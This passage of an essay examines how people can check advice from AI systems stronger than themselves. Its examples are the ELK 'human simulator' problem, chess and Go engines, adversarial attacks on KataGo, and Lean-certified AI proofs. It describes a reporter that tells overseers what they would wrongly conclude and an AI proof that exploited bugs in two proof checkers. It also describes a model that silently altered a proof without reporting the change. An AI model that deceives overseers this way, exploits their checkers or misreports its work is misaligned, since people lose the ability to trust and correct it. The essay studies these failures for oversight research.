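*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera would show if the AI carried out a given plan. The AI runs many plans through the predictor and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to people. Most plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the footage. They would approve a plan that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal as readily as one that stops a thief.

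But the predictor must have taken the fake into account to forecast the footage correctly. Developers could add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened.

Two different kinds of reporter would score perfectly in that training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person watching the footage would conclude. If the footage clearly shows a thief taking the diamond, both answer that it is gone. If a perfect fake hides the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

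More training cases don't help, because people grade every answer. Suppose people judge all 10,000 cases correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator then both score 10,000. If hidden tricks fool people in 100 of those cases, the human simulator still scores 10,000 but the direct translator scores only 9,900, so training favours the simulator. Someone who consults a human simulator will never catch it in an error, because it always agrees with what they would have concluded themselves. They will be right as often as they would have been without an adviser, and probably more confident.

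Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and found a possible failure in each. In one, a trusted person would operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the correct answers. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics nobody knows.

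Other AI systems could teach people the missing physics. But training may need far fewer resources to find useful patterns than any process that people can follow. For example, building a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than building one that only predicts the shape. Christiano and colleagues therefore think that debate and similar methods wouldn't solve this problem even if they worked as hoped.

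Developers could also favour the simpler reporter. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only has to locate each fact in the predictor. But translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of human reasoning takes a million lines of code and translation takes one line for every thousand variables in the predictor. With 100 million variables, the translator needs 100,000 lines and is simpler than the human simulator. With 10 billion, it needs 10 million lines, so developers who favour the simpler reporter would get the human simulator. A safeguard of this kind could work on every model that developers had tested and then fail on a larger one.

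The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal, submitted to the centre's contest, that compares two situations with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by changing its answers whenever any hidden detail changed, whether or not the new answers were true.

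These failures are possibilities. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure, however unlikely. Their argument shows that good marks on questions people can answer wouldn't reveal whether ordinary training had produced a human simulator. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

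### Whether the AI's concepts translate into ours

A direct translator can exist only if human concepts correspond to something in the AI. The correspondence may be simple. If a predictor records what is at every point in space, it is easy to look up whether the diamond is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues compare finding the correspondence to working with the source code of a simulation that contains our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but given the code, they might find in a few years which parts correspond to everyday objects, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it.

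The objection is that the AI's best model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that predicts the long-term course of a society from principles that leave out what any individual believes or wants. They worry more about models whose workings don't match any abstraction people would recognise.

Researchers can use chess to test whether an AI's knowledge can be translated into human concepts, because they know which concepts to look for. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts represented inside it, which is some evidence that such translation is possible.

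Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a less encouraging pattern in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it play so well. A translator could still read those concepts from the early layers, but it might be unable to explain in human terms how the network gets from those layers to its choice of move, which is what a player asking for advice would want to know.

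### What a grandmaster can check

Chess players have more experience than anyone of taking advice from a machine that outplays them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that by the early 2000s top players were saying they couldn't match the best chess programs, called engines, running on ordinary PCs.

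A grandmaster who doubts an engine's move can still test it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, prepares for a sacrifice a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. The sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and it would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

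The grandmaster can find out what AlphaZero's odd-looking bishop move achieves by playing out its line and comparing it with one where the bishop goes straight to its natural square. The grandmaster can also take Black's side and try any defence, and the engine has to answer each one. This is much like an interactive proof, where a weak verifier learns more by choosing the questions. If the line ends in forced checkmate, the grandmaster doesn't need to trust the engine.

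Most lines don't end that way. In a quiet position, with no captures or threats to calculate, the engine gives a number that summarises how good the position is for each side. Playing out a line only leads to another quiet position with another number. There are also too many lines to check them all. Bilalić and colleagues compare the number of possible continuations eight moves ahead to the number of stars in the galaxy. Even a champion can be baffled by strong play in quiet positions. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes how Deep Blue gradually built up its position in the second game of the 1997 match and then denied Kasparov any counterplay. Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating.

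In principle, people could test such a number by playing games from the position. Suppose an engine estimates that White should win 55% of games from a position that a grandmaster considers even. If every game ends in a win or a loss, it takes about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At four hours each, that is more than 3,000 hours of play to test one evaluation. The result would also reflect White's chances when people play, which may differ from White's chances when the players make far fewer mistakes. An engine could play the games against itself much faster, but anyone who accepted the result would be relying on the engine's skill for both sides.

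Players therefore trust the number because engines that use such numbers keep winning. They check outcomes for the engine as a whole and defer to it on particular evaluations. Researchers also defer to engines. When Bilalić and colleagues measured the quality of elite players' moves since 1985, they compared the moves with eng\ines' recommendations because no human expert could provide a better standard.

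### The human partner

Engines didn't make human judgement useless at once. In 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Their success suggests that a good human partner's contribution had already shifted from chess judgement to managing the engines, for example by deciding which one to believe and which lines it should examine further.

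Engines have become much stronger since then. AlphaZero appeared in 2017, and in 2020 Stockfish, a leading free engine, adopted some of the same neural-network methods. The more often any adviser is right, the more likely overruling it is to do harm, so the best partner for a very strong engine almost never interferes.

The growing strength of engines suggests that the human partner's value has declined since 2005. Tournament results are weak evidence either way, because they don't separate the person's contribution from the software's. But grandmasters who can't beat an engine probably can't often tell when to overrule it.

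### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If the person checking an AI's advice can learn from the AI, the gap between them may shrink. Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach those ideas to some of the world's strongest players.

When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible lines of play and chooses one. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal numbers that were stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions, and discarded the 97.6% of candidates that failed. They also removed 27% of the rest because they described AlphaZero's games no better than they described human games.

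Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
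| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An overall difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The cause of the improvement is less certain because, as Schut and colleagues note, the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. When they tested weaker versions of AlphaZero, they controlled for this by training some versions on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison.

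A puzzle also counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The experiment shows that experts can learn to predict a stronger player, and their comments suggest that they understood many of its plans. It doesn't show that they could have caught AlphaZero in a mistake, because the scoring treated all its moves as correct. Even after the lessons, they chose a different move on more than half of the puzzles.

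The method does avoid the human simulator, because Schut and colleagues read the concepts from AlphaZero's internal workings instead of training it to describe its ideas in a way that people would approve of. The grandmasters then judged whether the concepts made sense. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a forum post about the work, mentions researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should continue to work on superhuman systems, at least in typical cases. But in chess, the researchers already knew that AlphaZero's moves were strong, because it wins. In other fields, they might extract a concept that people found convincing and have no way to tell whether it was any good.

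### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Machines overtook people in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. A year later, a stronger version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Ke has said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version by 89 games to 11.

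*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no human player has exceeded 3,900. If the Elo formula holds across such a wide gap, the best human player in history would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

People have nevertheless learned from these programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to assess 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had hardly changed for 66 years, but it rose markedly after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

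Shin and colleagues used KataGo to rate the moves, and players now train with similar programs, so some of the improvement could be imitation. But they also found gains that memory alone can't explain. About 60% of the moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Players also improved after the twentieth move, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before, and in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendation.

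Another study, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise, compared players who had access to the new programs with Korean players who had no access because they were in the army. Only the players with access improved significantly. This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement, because the two groups played in the same years.

The change may have started before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence increased from about 2008, when programs weaker than AlphaGo were already improving, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. In balanced positions, people still made more errors as fights accumulated, while the programs seemed to keep their error rates low.

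People who learn from an AI adviser also become less independent when they check its advice. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, professional players' moves have matched those of a superhuman program much more often since such programs became public in 2017. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess experts surveyed agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style between players. Players who learn from the same program may share its mistakes as well as its insights.

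### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

KataGo turned out to have a serious flaw. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any person. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it plays badly by ordinary standards.

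The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger. It typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate falls only one move before the capture. Having people check only the answers an AI is unsure about worked in fact-checking, but it wouldn't have exposed this mistake.

Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without any computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

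KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding such positions to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences, training a new attacker against each. One defence was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer.

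| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

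The defences made attacks harder and protected the program against attackers it had already faced, but none stopped a new one. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A novice who knows about this trick can avoid the mistake that the superhuman program keeps making, and Tseng and colleagues note that people find all the variations about equally easy to handle.

Here a weak checker can correct a far stronger adviser, but only if the checker knows where to look. That knowledge came from training the ring attacker, which took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had been studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw.

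KataGo still gives excellent advice for ordinary games, where such rings rarely matter. Its record in those games was accurate but didn't show how it would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. A track record justifies deference only on questions like those in the record, and even years of public use may not show which questions are different.

### Where the comparison fails

Games make it unusually easy to trust an adviser whose individual moves nobody can check. The rules are fixed and the winner is clear. Each game ends within hours, so hundreds of results build up quickly. Players can also return to a position and try a different move, which is how a grandmaster can work out what purpose AlphaZero's bishop served. A government that follows advice on a treaty can't return to the decision ten years later and try the alternative.

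Replays also made it possible to find KataGo's flaw. The attacker could lose game after game to a fixed copy of the program, without consequence, until it learned how to win. Testing an AI adviser on treaties this way would require a simulation of world politics accurate enough to trust, and checking that simulation might be as hard as checking the advice.

Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't make a Go program reliable against attack, they will probably find it harder in more open-ended fields. This is plausible but not certain. The researchers suspect the flaw comes from training a program only against itself, which may leave it ignorant of strategies it would never use. An adviser trained on a wide range of human writing might have different blind spots, and perhaps fewer of this kind.

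Chess and Go programs learn from who wins, so training rewards a winning move even if people dislike it. This gives them no push towards becoming human simulators, and their evaluations can be right even when every grandmaster disagrees. When the results of advice take decades or never arrive, developers have to train the AI largely on what people think of its answers, which could turn it into a human simulator.

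## Mathematics and physics: AI results checked by machines and by experts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. One mathematician involved called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. An AI's work is easier to check in mathematics than in chess. Players trust an engine's evaluation of a quiet position because the engine keeps winning. A mathematical AI doesn't need such a record if it supplies a certificate, here a complete proof in a form that a simple program can test. Developers can also reward an AI for proofs that pass the test, whether or not people find them convincing, so this training doesn't push it towards becoming a human simulator.

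### How a proof checker works

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its trusted core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. For example, a textbook might prove that the square of an even number is even by writing the number as 2*k* and noting that its square, 4*k*², equals 2 × 2*k*². A Lean proof also has to justify each equality from the rules of arithmetic, or cite a library theorem that does, and the kernel rejects the proof if any justification is invalid.

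Everything outside the kernel counts as untrusted. The test is the same whether a student, a great mathematician or an AI wrote the proof, which is how a certificate removes the link between the adviser's ability and the difficulty of checking. A theorem may need ideas that no person has had, but the kernel only has to apply its rules to each step. Its work depends on how long the proof is and how much computation the steps take. Long chains in which every step is necessary, which defeat a human judge who is right 99% of the time on each one, are routine for it. (Debate tries to get by with a few human judgements where no such certificate exists.)

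Machines can usually check proofs quickly. Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs build on, has about 2.5 million lines and nearly 300,000 theorems. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of Lean's newer checkers can check all of it in about 100 seconds. Very long proofs are harder to check. One recent project exceeds 50 million lines, some people propose libraries of more than a billion, and de Moura says the present way of running extra checkers won't cope with that.

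Until recently, the main obstacle was writing the certificates. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising his proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI, Claude, had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. AI-written code tends to be longer than necessary, so the line counts exaggerate the difference in scale, but the time saved is still very large.

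### What people still have to read

The kernel can establish that a proof proves a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

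That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that weakened the theorem would be more dangerous. Suppose the formal statement covered only positive numbers and exponents that are multiples of 4. Fermat could have proved that version, and a Lean proof of it would pass the kernel while leaving most of the theorem unproved.

The amount people have to read varies greatly. A statement may take one line if Mathlib already contains the definitions, which experts have vetted. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 extra lines to state. The company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have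 carefully checked the most intricate ones. He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made it false. But a mistake that made the statement easier to prove would not have prevented a proof.

Reading a definition also takes more than knowing the notation. *Ascertaining Learning* points out that students often learn to recite the formal definition of a limit without being able to decide whether a function satisfies it. The kernel therefore leaves people much less to check, but what remains still requires an expert.

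### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, would put the tightest possible limits on how many primes there are below any given number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at 100 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would take one person about 85 years.

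The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. The certification followed four questions Buzzard had set out a week earlier for AI-written proofs.

1. Does the formal statement say what it should? The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.
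2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement rather than a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an inert export, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

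The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the proof depends on and found no errors.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. By the next day, six checkers had accepted it in a five-hour run. The new version had to pass the same tests as the original, so nobody had to check whether the rewrite preserved the original argument. At 100 lines an hour, a person could read it in 19 weeks.

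This is the clearest case so far of people verifying something far beyond what they could have produced or even read, and they did so without assuming that Claude was competent or honest. But the statement was unusually well suited to this kind of checking, because it was short and specialists had agreed on it before anyone had a proof. That won't be true of most things people ask an AI to prove.

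### When the checker has a bug

An adviser's ability matters again if the adviser can find a flaw in the checker. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

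The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the proof exploited both. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of an obviously false statement, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of that report.

Independent proof checkers protect very well against accidental errors. They protect less well against an AI that searches for a flawed proof they would all accept, but the AI would still have to find a bug in each checker, which gets harder with every checker added.

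Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blamed designs that put too much into the kernel. He also doubted the value of independent checking, because he knew of no case of it catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Although these bugs were found through a deliberate search, they are the kind of evidence Paulson had found lacking.

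Lean's developers also wanted a checker that was itself proved correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner built one, con-leche, shortly before the Riemann proof appeared. Claude wrote most of it under his supervision, along with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. This is partly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and an Anthropic model wrote both the checker and the Riemann proof. But the Riemann proof also passed checkers that other people wrote in several programming languages. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unprompted.

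People who accept a certificate still trust a small amount of software, which anyone can inspect and rerun. Each repair to that software makes it more reliable for every later proof. A human judge who learns to spot one AI's tricks gains no such lasting advantage.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians argued about trusting machines long before AI could prove theorems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, meaning go through it from beginning to end and see that it holds. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because of a computer's output, and he thought this made their knowledge of it more like an experimental result.

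Hales's original 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture raised the same problem for referees. It combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. After several years of work, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99% certain the proof was right but couldn't certify all of it. In response, Hales led a project to formalise the proof, which finished in 2014.

Formalisation addresses the referees' concern better than Tymoczko's. The referees couldn't fully examine the special-purpose calculation, and formalisation replaced it with a proof that a general checker tests down to the axioms. But nobody can survey the formal proof either, so confidence in it still depends on a machine having worked properly. This hardly matters for deciding whether a theorem is true, because people make far more mistakes than a kernel when they follow thousands of steps.

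It matters more for understanding why a theorem is true. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they are. A result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, comes first because it has both a human-readable proof and a Lean version. The Riemann proof comes last.

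Rubinstein's working guide to the Riemann proof shows how much people understood two days after the proof's release. The 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. At that point, mathematicians had better grounds for believing the theorem than for believing most published results, but they could only partly explain why it was true.

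Certification is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime. The test is guaranteed to be right if a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, and Alpöge's proof covers that form. Programmers can now rely on the guarantee without knowing anything about the proof.

Someone who wants to change the question needs more than a checker's acceptance of the proof. In Cook's example, drone software had a formal guarantee that held only if two objects flew at exactly the same altitude. A person who understood the proof might see whether a difference of one metre mattered, but someone who knew only that the checker had accepted it would have to ask the AI for another proof, and might not think to ask.

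Many mathematicians also think the purpose of their work is understanding. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) was amazed by the proof but keeps telling students that mathematics isn't a race to prove things "by button pressing". *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was formalising a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company's AI finished first. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, then decided it was easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI. The AI's formal proof had confirmed a theorem that nobody doubted, and its code was of little use for anything else.

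### Papers without full certificates

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. About 45% came with some Lean code, and the company later withdrew three of the others because of a sign error. That leaves nearly 400 that people must check some other way. If refereeing one took a specialist 40 hours, refereeing them all would take about eight work-years. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of those papers are wrong, because errors go unnoticed until someone reads a paper carefully.

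Even the code can be misleading. Xena counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Buzzard expects that most of the code would pass his four tests, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically on the collection.

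A Lean proof can also be valid when the written proof beside it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The written proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof by using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without reporting the change.

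Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. For one estimate, the paper assumes that a function is smooth to four more orders than the conclusion requires, while the closest Lean version assumes five and so proves less. They say the written argument still needs ordinary refereeing, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn from such a paper, because the machine hasn't checked the part people can read. Avigad and colleagues consider the Navier–Stokes theorem almost certainly correct but its written proof mostly incomprehensible, and they call most of the write-ups in the October release "impenetrable".

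Experts are coping partly by using AI themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can formalise their own papers. AI can also look for mistakes in work that has not been formalised. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, as Torres reports.

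As with software bugs, people can easily confirm a specific error that an AI points out. But if several AI models report no mistakes in a paper, they may all have missed the same flaw.

People can understand an AI's result more easily when the AI's developers present it well. Avigad and colleagues praise two such results, which added to understanding and were then built on by other mathematicians. One was OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The other was Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis.

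### When the experts' answers are wrong

Theoretical physicists rarely have a certificate, but they do have quick partial tests. For example, a formula for an energy must come out in units of energy, and a formula for fast-moving objects must agree with the ordinary one at low speeds. These tests almost never reject a right answer, but many wrong answers pass them, so physicists usually also compare a result with one that an expert has worked out.

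Once an AI makes fewer mistakes than the experts, comparing its answers with theirs no longer measures its accuracy. Training on the experts' answers would then reward a human simulator, a model that answers as the experts would, including their mistakes.

When an AI is more accurate than the experts checking it, an expert who finds a mismatch should suspect their own work first. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time and the experts 92%, their errors are unrelated, and they never give the same wrong answer. When exactly one of them is right, it is the AI about 81% of the time.

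If the AI can say where it thinks the expert's calculation went wrong, the expert can recheck that step instead of deferring. Experts may be able to settle such disputes well after they have stopped being the more reliable calculators. This procedure can't reveal a mistake that the expert and the AI both make, because their answers agree and nobody looks again. An AI that learned physics from the experts' own textbooks could share quite a few of their mistakes.

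### What experiments can check, and how long they take

A correct calculation shows what follows from a theory, but only observation can show whether the theory describes the world. In some fields, this takes little time. If an AI claims that a program is faster, people can time it in seconds, and a robotic laboratory can try a recipe for a new material within days. Tests in fundamental physics can take much longer. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, and they detected gravitational waves in 2015, 99 years after Einstein predicted them. A better adviser could suggest a cheaper experiment, but a clinical trial that measures survival after five years would still take at least five years.

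Experimental results also have to be interpreted. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned whether it had identified the compounds correctly. The robots had done real chemistry, but the claim of success depended on a disputable reading of the measurements. Another system, ChemCrow, gives a language model chemistry tools. When GPT-4 judged its own work there, it couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

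Computer experiments should be the easiest to repeat, because anyone with the code and enough computing power can rerun them. Of the 24 working research systems in the survey, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a particular run. Without either, a reader could inspect the code but not confirm that it had produced the published result. Better record-keeping would solve that problem, but it would help much less with research that has neither a formal test nor an experiment, where the survey finds that the model's own judgement often remains the main check.

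## Strategic and value-laden advice

Suppose a government joins a trade bloc on an AI's advice, and fifteen years later the country is richer. The government still doesn't know whether the advice was right, because it can't see how the country would have done outside the bloc. No easily checked proof or quick experiment can settle a choice like this, so AI advice on it may cross the threshold where people can no longer verify it while the AI is still a fairly mediocre adviser.

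### What one outcome can show

Suppose one strategy succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, somebody would need about 356 independent trials of each:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356.

Here 0.65 is the average success rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A government that faced the choice every year and alternated between the strategies would need 712 years. Most national decisions of this kind come up once. If the government thinks its strategy is equally likely to have a 70% or a 60% chance of success, one success raises the probability that the chance is 70% from 50% to only 54%, and one failure lowers it to 43%.

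Larger differences take fewer trials to detect, but telling a 90% rate from a 50% rate still takes about 20 trials of each. Countries copy one another's policies and go through the same recessions, so their results aren't independent, and comparing them helps less than it might seem to.

Some policy advice is much easier to test than advice about military alliances, which a government can't assign at random. A ministry choosing between two reading programmes can randomly assign 712 schools to them and have an answer within a year or two.

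Slow results are also a problem because newer systems will have replaced the AI that gave the advice by the time the results arrive. Even a clear success is therefore weak evidence about the AI in use by then.

That leaves the reasons for the advice to check. Suppose a checker judges advice correctly with probability *c*, whether the advice is right or wrong. The checker then catches a share *c* of wrong advice and rejects a share 1 − *c* of right advice. By the *d*/*f* test, checking helps only if *c* is greater than *p*, the adviser's own accuracy. For example, a checker who judges strategies correctly 60% of the time loses accuracy by overruling an adviser who is right 61% of the time.

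For strategic advice, though, nobody has scored enough past answers to know *p*, and beyond the threshold both checking and deferring may do badly.

### Value premises

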